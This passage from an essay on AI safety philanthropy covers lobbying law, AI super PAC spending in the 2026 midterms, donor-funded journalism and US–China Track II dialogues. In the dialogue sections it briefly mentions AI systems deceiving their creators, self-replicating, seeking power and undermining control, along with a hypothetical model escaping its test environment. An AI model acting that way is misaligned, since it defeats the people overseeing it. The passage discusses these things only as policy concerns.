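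How much a donor should spend on private testing depends on how likely the public institute is to stop publishing. Suppose a private team costs $10 million a year. In a year when the institute publishes, the team mostly repeats the institute's work and does $4 million worth of good. In a year when it doesn't, the team does $30 million worth. The team is then worth its cost if the chance that the institute won't publish in a given year is above about 23 per cent. CAISI already publishes little or nothing about American models, so a donor who accepts roughly these numbers should pay for a full team now.

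A small reserve makes more sense in Britain, where UK AISI looks unlikely to fall silent. Suppose $1 million a year keeps a set of tests up to date and a few specialists available, so that the full team could start six months sooner if the institute did fall silent. If those six months would be worth $15 million and cost $5 million to run, the net gain would be $10 million, and the reserve would pay for itself if the chance of silence in any year were above 10 per cent. At a 2 per cent chance, the donor would do better to help UK AISI publish its methods in enough detail for others to repeat them.

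A private evaluator's most valuable preparation may be a signed agreement with developers. It should guarantee access to models before release, with safeguards off where the test requires it, and the right to publish without the company's approval, apart from a short delay to fix dangerous flaws. Companies will be more willing to sign while relations are good than during a scandal. Donors can help by paying for security that meets the developers' standards, since a company has good reason to withhold a model without safeguards from a group that might let someone steal it.

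Other precautions cost very little. An archive of official web pages would have kept a public copy of the testing agreements that the Commerce Department deleted in May. A fellowship awarded quickly could keep a specialist in the field after a sudden dismissal. Money set aside for legal advice would make it harder for a threat alone to stop a small group from publishing. Donors could also pay two years of a grant in advance to an evaluator whose work is likely to cause trouble, so that pressure on the donor doesn't immediately affect the evaluator.

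None of this would give a private group an institute's official access or the power to demand a company's records. Staff who leave CAISSI can take their skills to a private laboratory, but not its confidential results. If those results include something alarming about an American model, only Congress, a court or the administration could get it released.

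## Advocacy and election spending

Congress could give CAISSI more money or order it to publish its results, but CAISSI may not campaign for either. Advocacy is work meant to change public policy or opinion, and lobbying is the part of it that urges lawmakers to act on particular legislation. A government can usually decide to move faster or take more political risk, but it can't decide to pay for lobbying, so lobbying is the clearest case of work that public institutes have to leave to donors. Donors also face legal limits, and the strictest apply to foundations.

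### Why governments don't pay for lobbying

A 1919 American law forbids federal agencies to spend public money on lobbying Congress unless Congress has expressly allowed it. Officials may still answer lawmakers' questions and send proposals through official channels, so CAISSI's staff can tell a committee what a bill would do, but they can't run adverts urging voters to call their senators. A non-profit with a federal grant can't charge lobbying to the grant, though it may usually lobby with its other money. However, a 501(c)(4) group, a kind of American non-profit that may lobby without limit, can't receive a federal grant if it lobbies at all.

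The British government's standard grant conditions also exclude lobbying of Parliament, ministers or political parties. In early 2016 ministers announced a broader ban, but scientists and charities objected that it could stop publicly funded researchers from offering advice, and the government replaced it later that year.

Without such rules, a government could use taxes to build support for itself, and taxpayers would have to pay for campaigns they oppose. The second concern also applies to tax-deductible private gifts. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that Congress may refuse to subsidise lobbying, and it treated a tax deduction as a kind of subsidy.

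### What American donors may fund

Private foundations, such as Good Ventures, face the tightest rules. A foundation owes a 20 per cent tax on anything it spends on lobbying, and far more if it doesn't correct the mistake. It can still publish balanced research on a policy question. It can also give unrestricted grants to charities that lobby, as long as it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying.

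Public charities, which raise money from a wider range of sources than foundations, may lobby a little. Both are 501(c)(3) organisations, so donors can deduct their gifts, but neither may support or oppose candidates. Most charities can choose a test that lets them spend on lobbying up to 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of their annual budget, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest. The total allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches with a budget of $17 million. No more than a quarter of the allowance may be spent on asking the public to contact lawmakers.

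Donors to a 501(c)(4) get no tax deduction, but the group may spend all its money on lobbying. It may also do some election work, as long as that isn't its main activity. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them, according to Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial rules. A super PAC must also publish its donors' names, which a 501(c)(4) usually doesn't have to do. A 501(c)(4) can give money to a super PAC, as Public First Action did with nearly $10 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The super PAC's filings then list the group but not its donors.

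Suppose an American donor with an income of $5 million gives away $1 million in cash. Since 2026, donors can deduct only the part of their gifts above 0.5 per cent of their income, which is $25,000 here. A deduction saves the richest taxpayers at most 35 cents on the dollar, so the donor saves 35 per cent of $975,000, or $341,250, in federal tax by giving to a charity or foundation.

| Recipient of $1 million | Cost to the donor | Lobbying it may buy | Election spending it may buy |
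|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | $658,750 | None | None |
| Public charity whose budget grows from $4 million to $5 million | $658,750 | $50,000 if the charity was already at its limit, up to $400,000 if it did no lobbying | None |
| 501(c)(4) group | $1 million | $1 million | Some, within the limit on its main activity |
| Super PAC | $1 million | Little, since its purpose is elections | $1 million |

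For the same personal cost, the donor could give $1 million to a charity or $658,750 to a 501(c)(4), so each dollar given to the 501(c)(4) has to achieve about one and a half times as much. That seems easy to meet if the donor wants a bill passed, since the charity could spend at most 40 per cent of the gift on lobbying. But it makes no sense to pay the extra for research that a charity could do just as well.

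The tax penalty disappears for smaller gifts. Someone who earns $3 million, for example, gets no deduction for giving $15,000 to a charity. The penalty can be larger for employees of AI companies who hold shares that have risen in value, because they avoid capital gains tax by giving the shares to a charity but owe it if they give them to a super PAC. Once money is in a foundation, the donor has taken the deduction and can't take the money back, so a rich donor who may want to lobby later should keep some money outside it.

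British tax law is more favourable to advocacy. A charity may campaign for a change in the law that furthers its charitable purpose, with no percentage limit on this work, although it can't exist only to campaign or support a party. A top-rate taxpayer can give such a charity £1 million at a personal cost of £550,000. Election spending is much more restricted, since outside groups must spend less than £1 million across the country in the run-up to a general election. The European Union relies more on registering lobbyists than on limiting them. For years it also paid running costs for environmental groups that lobbied in Brussels, but in 2024 the European Commission told them not to spend its grants on lobbying. Governments can therefore fund advocacy where the law allows it, but this funding is open to the same objections that led others to ban it.

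### How far industry outspends safety groups on lobbying

Advocates often say that the AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000. That would be a ratio of more than 300 to one.

Lobbying filings support the first number only if the industry is defined loosely. Lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from work that touched on AI in the first three quarters of 2025, or about $123 million at an annual rate. But each filing lists the issues covered and gives one total for the quarter, without dividing the money among them. The whole fee from a hospital group that lobbied mainly on drug prices and briefly on AI could therefore be counted. More than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of the year, and many of them don't build it.

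Eight of the largest technology companies spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, or about $72 million at an annual rate, according to Issue One, a non-profit that studies money in politics. That includes lobbying on competition, tax and children's safety. Specialist AI developers were still small lobbyists in 2024, when OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. AI companies therefore probably spent well below $100 million specifically on AI policy in 2025, though nobody can work out the amount from the filings.

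The $310,000 figure is harder to check because the claim usually comes without the group's name. If the figure comes from a lobbying filing, it leaves out most of what an advocacy group does, such as polling, advertising and policy research. ARI, itself a 501(c)(4) advocacy group, received $3 million from Coefficient Giving in August 2024 alone. Industry clearly outspends safety groups on lobbying, but the 300-to-one ratio compares a very broad count with a very narrow one.

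### What the super PACs raised and spent

In elections, by contrast, groups favouring safety or tighter control of AI companies outspent the industry side. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms, with $44.4 million from those groups and $27.9 million from the industry side. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Trackers differ partly because they count different groups. *The AI factions* also gives both $3.2 million and $4.8 million for the industry's spending in one Senate race.

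Leading the Future, the main industry network, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million, by its own account. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The network supports light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws.

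The super PAC announced much more money than its filings showed. It had received just over $50 million by the end of 2025 (The Texas Tribune, 2026). In April it announced more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), but by June it had raised more than $75 million (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Affiliates may have held some of the difference, and some was probably pledges. At least one large gift never arrived. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, and the super PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. It finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

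On the other side, the largest network is Public First, which has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to its non-profit, Public First Action. The group doesn't publish a list of donors, but its leader, Brad Carson, said employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also given, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The two networks' aims overlap, according to the same article, since both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online. They disagree most about whether federal law should override state law.

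Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked candidates close to the industry. Their backers include Democratic donors, teachers' unions and technology workers.

Much of the "safety" money therefore comes from a frontier developer and people who work for one. Anthropic may sincerely want stronger rules, but it also has a commercial interest in what those rules require. Even though the safety side outspent its opponents, a foundation or individual without shares in an AI company can still contribute money free of that interest.

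### How their candidates did

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and other groups brought the total in his favour to $19 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and told both companies in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either, according to Fortune (2026).

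Leading the Future had spent money to defeat the losing candidate, but the winner has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took the group's lack of public celebration as a sign that it knew it hadn't caused the result. Public First had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and lost.

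Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to WIRED reporting cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its Republican arm and a related super PAC made the largest bet on a close race, spending $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost by about four points to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

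| Group | Results in the closer or most watched races |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Republicans lost in South Carolina, Montana's 1st district and North Carolina's 1st; a Democrat won in Florida's 25th |
| Public First, Democratic arm | Won in Colorado's 8th, Ohio's 7th, Pennsylvania's 7th and California's 11th |
| Public First, Republican arm | Lost in Texas's 9th and 35th, Alabama's 2nd and Florida's 25th; won in Nebraska's Senate race |
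| Tomorrow Together | All six of its targets, all Republicans, lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | All five of its targets, four Republicans and a Democrat, lost |

Gage's conclusion that Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered in November leaves out Florida's 25th district, which Sataua counts among the most competitive. The Democrat Jared Moskowitz won there by five points. Leading the Future spent about $260,000 supporting him, while Public First spent $857,000 supporting his Republican opponent. The other two groups' perfect record of 11 victories also counts Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups opposed him, so the victories were over ten people.

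### What the results say about influence

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats in November. In every race in the table between a Democrat and a Republican, the Democrat won, whichever side of the AI dispute was spending. Public First provides the best comparison because it backed candidates in both parties. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, which is hard to explain if its advertising was the deciding factor.

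Win rates are even less informative when a group can choose easy races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, which claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and about half its money had backed losing candidates. Leading the Future copied much of Fairshake's approach. White's newsletter, Citation Needed, runs a tracker that marks an industry's goal as achieved when the candidate it supported wins or the one it opposed loses. The tracker is a useful record of outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the money changed them.

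A victory also does not show that voters share a group's views on AI. Before the March primary in Texas, Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advert for Chris Gober, who won the Republican nomination. The advert called him a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. The spending may have gained the group influence by making Gober grateful, but only his later votes could show that.

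A super PAC can also influence lawmakers it never targets, by making them fear becoming targets. This was probably the main purpose of the attack on Bores. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes but thinks members of Congress will now fear the industry's money less. He expects Congress to pass tough safety standards in early 2027, with a narrower override of state laws than the industry wanted. If he is right, Leading the Future's money bought very little. But this is a forecast by a journalist at Transformer, whose main funder has been Coefficient Giving, and the bill would still need Trump's signature. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

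Voters seem to care about the subject. They opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and in one poll 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Voters who dislike data centres also don't necessarily want safety testing, since some of them were probably worried about electricity bills.

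The midterms are weak evidence that donors should buy more election adverts. The safety side spent $44.4 million in a year when many of its preferred candidates would probably have won anyway, and its most expensive effort failed. The best argument for the spending is that it showed lawmakers that somebody would defend them if the industry attacked. That could matter a lot, but donors can't confirm it from the election results.

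### Whether to move money from research to advocacy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was an advocacy group that wanted Congress to license the most dangerous AI systems after independent audits. In two years it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff. It ran out of money and closed in 2025. As it shut down, it argued that the people working on AI governance had their priorities wrong because there were about three researchers for every advocate.

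CAIP argued that good policy ideas don't reach Congress by themselves. Its director estimated that a typical congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, which isn't enough to read one serious paper. Somebody has to turn the research into a bill and explain it in person. Without a law, developers can also ignore any safety technique that slows them down or costs them money, even if researchers have shown that it works.

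The funding gap is partly due to tax rules. Foundations and most donor-advised funds, the charitable accounts that many rich Americans give through, can't easily support 501(c)(4) groups. Individuals can, so advocacy is one area where a moderately rich person may have a comparative advantage over a foundation with a hundred times the money.

One former CAIP employee guessed that about $20 million a year went to direct advocacy, or 2.5 per cent of an estimated $800 million for AI safety as a whole. Both numbers are very rough. The same $20 million would be 4 per cent of the roughly $490 million that the six large funders described earlier gave in 2025. Both shares are small, but the right share may also be small, because one good lobbyist may be able to use the work of ten researchers. The $20 million guess also predates the large sums spent on the 2026 elections, although little of that money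 went to the patient work with congressional staff that CAIP was doing.

Lobbying for public budgets is the easiest kind of advocacy to value. If a $500,000 effort made CAISSI five percentage points more likely to get the $28 million the president requested rather than $10 million, it would bring in an expected $900,000 of public money in the first year. A donor who thinks CAISSI's work is worth paying for would struggle to do better with a direct grant, and CAISSI can't do the lobbying itself.

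Opponents of a shift towards advocacy worry most about making AI safety a partisan cause. If voters come to see it as a Democratic issue, Republicans may block even modest measures. CAIP argued that AI was entering politics whatever safety groups did, and that careful advocates with friends in both parties could limit the damage. It cultivated both Republican and Democratic offices. The House science committee's unanimous vote for CAISSI's authorisation bill suggests that this approach can work on narrow questions. The midterms are less encouraging, because Public First tried to support both parties and most of the Republicans it backed lost, while the groups that attacked Republicans could claim a perfect record. Donors who respond by funding more attacks on Republicans will make the issue more partisan. A few Republicans offer a less partisan model. Doug Fiefia, whom the White House pressed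 to drop an AI transparency bill in Utah, won a state senate seat while openly attacking the industry's political spending.

Advocates can also get a bad law passed. Congress seldom repeals whole statutes, so a licensing system designed for the models of 2026 might remain in force after it stopped making sense. Supporters reply that lawmakers can include an expiry date or require Congress to renew the law every few years. These measures help with outdated rules, but less with rules that were harmful from the start or that large companies learn to use against smaller rivals.

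Political spending by safety donors risks provoking the industry, which has far more money in reserve. If a foundation spends $5 million on a campaign, a group of investors may spend $50 million against it. In 2026, however, the industry moved first, and safety donors organised largely in response. Both sides then spent heavily on one Manhattan primary, where much of the money probably cancelled out. Lobbying on a technical bill draws less attention than a television campaign, so it should provoke less opposing spending per dollar.

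CAIP's history doesn't clearly support either side. It persuaded three congressional offices to change draft bills in ways it thought improved safety, and it publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. But it also hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and two founding members left early after disagreements about its direction. A funder could have turned it down for those reasons while believing strongly in advocacy.

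### How to judge an advocacy grant

Suppose a campaign costs $5 million and has a 3 per cent chance of getting a law passed that is worth $500 million to society, and a 1 per cent chance of producing a bad law or a backlash that costs $400 million. Its expected value is $15 million minus $4 million, or $11 million, more than twice its cost. But nobody can tell from a grant application whether the chance of harm is 1 per cent or 2.5 per cent, and at 2.5 per cent the expected value falls to $5 million, so the campaign would only break even.

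Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a political writer and former grantmaker, offered a way round this problem in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011). They argued that funders should mostly judge advocates rather than individual campaigns. Laws have too many causes for anyone to trace one back to a single grant, and a campaign can fail for years before an unexpected event makes it succeed. A good group notices when conditions change, adjusts its plans and has a reputation that makes others want to work with it. To identify such groups, a funder has to talk to legislators' staff, allies and even opponents, and be suspicious of every group's account of its own success. Teles and Schmitt also advised funders to judge their advocacy grants together, much as a hits-based funder would.

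By this standard, CAIP's 400 meetings count for little, since a group can hold many meetings without persuading anyone. The three changes to bills count for more, especially if the offices involved confirm that CAIP prompted them. Donors shouldn't write off Public First for losing in New York or give Tomorrow Together a larger grant for its six wins in a Democratic landslide. They would learn more by asking Republican staff who disagree with Public First whether they still take its calls.

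A funder that relies on trusted contacts will tend to support people those contacts already know, and an incompetent group with charming leaders could survive for years. The funder can reduce this risk by writing down in advance what a group expects to change within two years, then asking people with no stake in the answer whether it did. It should also give several groups a fair chance before concluding that advocacy doesn't work.

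For most individual donors who can afford to lose the tax deduction, a few gifts to 501(c)(4) groups with good reputations in both parties look better than another contribution to a super PAC. Foundations can legally support advocacy by giving unrestricted money to public charities that haven't used up their lobbying allowance, and by funding the research on which advocates rely.

### Donor-funded journalism

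Journalism borders on advocacy. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit close to the AI safety movement that Coefficient Giving has supported, has pledged $10 million by the end of 2027 for newsrooms and independent reporters covering AI (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). An American charity can fund this work with tax-deductible donations because reporting isn't lobbying as long as it doesn't urge people to support a particular bill or candidate.

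Reporting can still have political effects. Hashim and Irwin say that Transformer's own articles helped cause the staff backlash that led Brockman to withdraw his $25 million. If so, a small donor-funded newsletter helped cost Leading the Future roughly three times what the super PAC spent against Bores. However, the journalists are assessing their own influence, and OpenAI's staff had other reasons to object. The articles may also have been fair, but donors can influence coverage without asking for anything false, by paying for more reporters on one subject than on another.

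Public money would bring a different problem, since a ministry would be paying for coverage of its own AI policy. Some countries address this by funding public broadcasters that are legally protected from ministers, so governments aren't barred from funding journalism as they are from lobbying. Private donors have no such structure and need to create their own distance from the newsrooms they fund. They can commit the money for several years, let editors choose the stories and reporters, and require every newsroom to name its funders beside the coverage. They should also expect some of that coverage to be about Coefficient Giving, Anthropic and the safety groups' own super PACs.

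## Dialogue between countries

Even if advocates get everything they want from Congress, the rules will change in only one country. China's best developers are not far behind the American leaders, and each government can point to the other as a reason not to slow down. Some safety measures will therefore need an understanding between rival governments, and private donors have often paid for the talks that precede such agreements.

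### Official and unofficial talks

In official talks, also called Track I, diplomats and other officials speak for their governments. In a Track II dialogue, scientists, retired officials and other experts speak only for themselves. Track 1.5 talks also include some serving officials, usually in a personal capacity.

In unofficial talks, a professor can suggest a possible concession, and if the other side reacts badly, the professor's government can say it was not involved. An official who suggests the same thing has already partly committed their government to it. Unofficial talks can also continue when relations break down. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Less than two months later, Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice to discuss AI.

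The drawback of Track II meetings is that participants can't make commitments for their governments, so the talks matter only if participants can later persuade people with that authority.

Governments can pay for such talks too. Norway's foreign ministry supported the secret meetings, at first between two Israeli academics and Palestinian officials, that led to the 1993 Oslo accords. But Norway was not a party to that conflict. If Washington paid for a meeting between American and Chinese scientists, the Chinese would reasonably treat it as an American government event. A private donor therefore has the clearest advantage when its own government is one of the rivals.

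### The Pugwash conferences

The main precedent is the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others signed a manifesto urging scientists to meet and assess the danger. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist, offered to pay for a meeting in his home village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The 22 participants in July 1957 included seven Americans, three Soviet scientists and the Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan, whose government the United States did not recognise.

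The scientists soon took up a problem that was blocking a ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors, whom the Soviet Union regarded as spies. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would reduce the need for inspections. Three months later Nikita Khrushchev offered John F. Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted more inspections, and the talks stalled. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, so it needed neither inspectors nor black boxes.

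It is impressive that an idea from an unofficial meeting reached two heads of government within months. But the treaty succeeded by leaving out the problem the scientists had tried to solve, and the Cuban missile crisis and public anger about radioactive fallout probably did more than the meeting to bring the treaty about.

Pugwash has a better claim to some credit for the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. At a conference in India in early 1964, American scientists argued that missile defences would only make the other side build more missiles. Soviet participants were mostly unconvinced, since defending their own cities seemed obviously good. The argument went on for years, partly in a smaller Soviet-American group that the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led with money from the Ford Foundation. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still arguing for missile defences to President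 Johnson.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives these contacts substantial credit for the change in Soviet thinking. Other explanations are that Moscow's own defences were expensive and unimpressive, and that the American plan to build defences gave Soviet leaders a reason to bargain. These are compatible with Evangelista's account, because leaders who wanted a deal still needed advisers who could explain why giving up a defence might make the country safer.

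Participants' access to their governments also mattered. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference in late 1960 and became Kennedy's science adviser weeks later. Soviet delegates needed official permission to attend, which made them less independent but also meant that someone in Moscow would listen to them afterwards. A donor hoping to repeat Pugwash should look for participants whose governments will listen to them, and should be patient, since the missile treaty came eight years after the meeting in India.

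### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest equivalent in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, organised the meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum now runs the series. It began as a project within FAR.AI and became an independent non-profit in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

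The table covers the first four meetings. It draws on the signatory lists in International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. These lists include some of the organisers' staff.

| Meeting | Hosts or partners | Signatories | From Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | FAR.AI, Russell's centre, Ditchley Foundation | 19 | 4 |
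| Beijing, March 2024 | The series' organisers | 24 | 13 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | 31 | 11 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 32 | 15 |

According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, Chinese and Western scientists at Ditchley, just before the Bletchley summit, asked governments to prevent worst-case outcomes and "rein in reckless competition". They also wanted an international process for coordinating on advanced AI.

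The signatories at the Beijing meeting were more specific, proposing "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that a system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. Others ruled out seeking power, deceiving their creators, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and carrying out cyberattacks. The signatories included ByteDance's head of research and the chief executive of Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. The next day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers.

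The Venice meeting was close to Track 1.5 because the signatories included a senior official from Singapore's technology regulator and the head of the country's AI safety institute. They called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for emergency agreements between states, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and money for research into ways to verify that others are keeping their word. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets out the plan in more detail. An international body would eventually set standards, and countries could require compliance for access to their markets.

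The Shanghai statement dealt with evidence that existing AI systems sometimes deceive people and undermine attempts to control them. Its signatories wanted mandatory safety testing, red lines that an international body could verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start. They then met Chinese officials and technology executives. Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the statement, also discussed AI safety in private meetings in China, according to aisafetychina's newsletter *Special Edition*.

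The Safe AI Forum and an Oxford University research group hosted the fifth meeting in London in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that the participants asked states to recognise the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat. Governments may find this narrower request easier to accept, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants criminals or terrorists to have such tools. It is still awkward for China, whose developers often release powerful models for anyone to download.

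These meetings cost little. The Packard Foundation, a large American family foundation, gave $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, according to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Together, the two grants would pay for less than five days of Redwood Research's work at the rate of its latest funding. A fairly small foundation can therefore matter in dialogue, but a donor the size of Coefficient Giving couldn't usefully spend a large share of its budget there.

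### Whether governments listened

*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* includes a claim by Zhang, one of the four conveners, that many governments, including China's, used the statements as a reference when making policy. As a convener, Zhang is hardly a neutral judge. The ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, also credits Track II statements, including those from Ditchley and Beijing, with informing later official negotiations in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. However, "informing" a negotiation can mean anything from supplying its central idea to being included in briefing materials.

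The evidence on companies is slightly more concrete. Two months after its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines, Zhipu joined 15 other companies in making safety commitments at the official AI summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments had negotiated those commitments, so Zhipu might well have signed anyway. Nothing in the series so far compares with Khrushchev's offer of the black boxes to Kennedy.

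One reason may be who attends. Among the Western frontier developers, only Anthropic had a staff member on the lists from Venice and Shanghai. No one signed for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba at any of the first four meetings. Many of the signatories had been warning about AI for years. Their agreement is useful evidence that Chinese and Western experts share some fears, but it doesn't show that the people who would have to obey a red line accept it.

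The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University run a separate, quieter US–China Track II dialogue on AI and national security. R. David Edelman, who has taken part for seven years, discussed it in Brookings' *From Geneva* on the sidelines of a UN conference in June 2026. By his account, both sides worry about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. The group has also worked on a shared glossary of AI terms, which is useful because negotiators can waste months if "control" means different things in the two languages.

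Other groups make single visits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* reports that staff of an American non-profit spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, asking whether there was common ground on the risk of losing control of AI, and concluded that there was. The visit was well timed, since Trump was due in Beijing the following month. But the visitors can't take credit for putting AI on the agenda, because the White House was already planning to discuss it.

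### The official channels that now exist

When donors paid for the first of these AI dialogues, they could say the two governments were barely discussing the subject. By late 2026 several official channels existed, but few did the same work as the donor-funded dialogues.

The AI summits that began at Bletchley have included both the United States and China. The governments at the first summit also commissioned a regular scientific review. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated advisers (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The report gives governments a common account of the evidence, but they do not negotiate through it. China does not belong to the network of national AI safety institutes.

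The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) notes that the UN held its first meeting of all its members on governing AI in July 2026. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mostly about adoption, growth and liberty. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A forum with those priorities is unlikely to settle how two rival powers should handle a dangerous model.

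Direct talks between the United States and China started slowly. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, but neither side gave details of their form or content (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. After Trump's summit with Xi in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue but the United States at first did not, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In July, people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the talks would take place in September (AsiaOne, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, 2026).

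US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China alert each other to AI incidents, but he kept controls on chip exports out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). On 26 September both governments announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel. In November Bessent said the dialogue would also cover sharing methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

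Now that the American and Chinese presidents discuss AI safety, there is less reason to hold private meetings whose main purpose is to show that Americans and Chinese can talk about it. Technical preparation has become more valuable, because officials who have agreed to report serious incidents must still decide what counts as one. A model's escape from its test environment for an hour might qualify, or such escapes might be too common to report. Engineers from both countries could work through 50 invented cases and mark where they disagree, without either government having to admit that a similar incident had happened.

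Private talks can also keep the two countries in contact when official talks lapse. The Venice and Shanghai dialogues both took place in the 28 months between the Geneva meeting and the next official talks on AI. The new official talks are part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so a fight over tariffs could interrupt them. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the dispute over AI chips was still unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting.

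An incident line can also fail during a crisis. In February 2023, after the American military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, the think-tank researchers Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore want the two sides to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. Track II groups that have met for years already have this habit, but an academic with the right contact in Beijing is a poor substitute for ministers speaking directly.

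### A donor-funded international institution

Some people want donors to do much more than pay for meetings. In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (2024), David Evan Harris and Anamitra Deb proposed that one or more philanthropists give tens of millions of dollars to set up a temporary world body for AI. Harris teaches at Berkeley, and Deb worked for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic funder. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published the paper.

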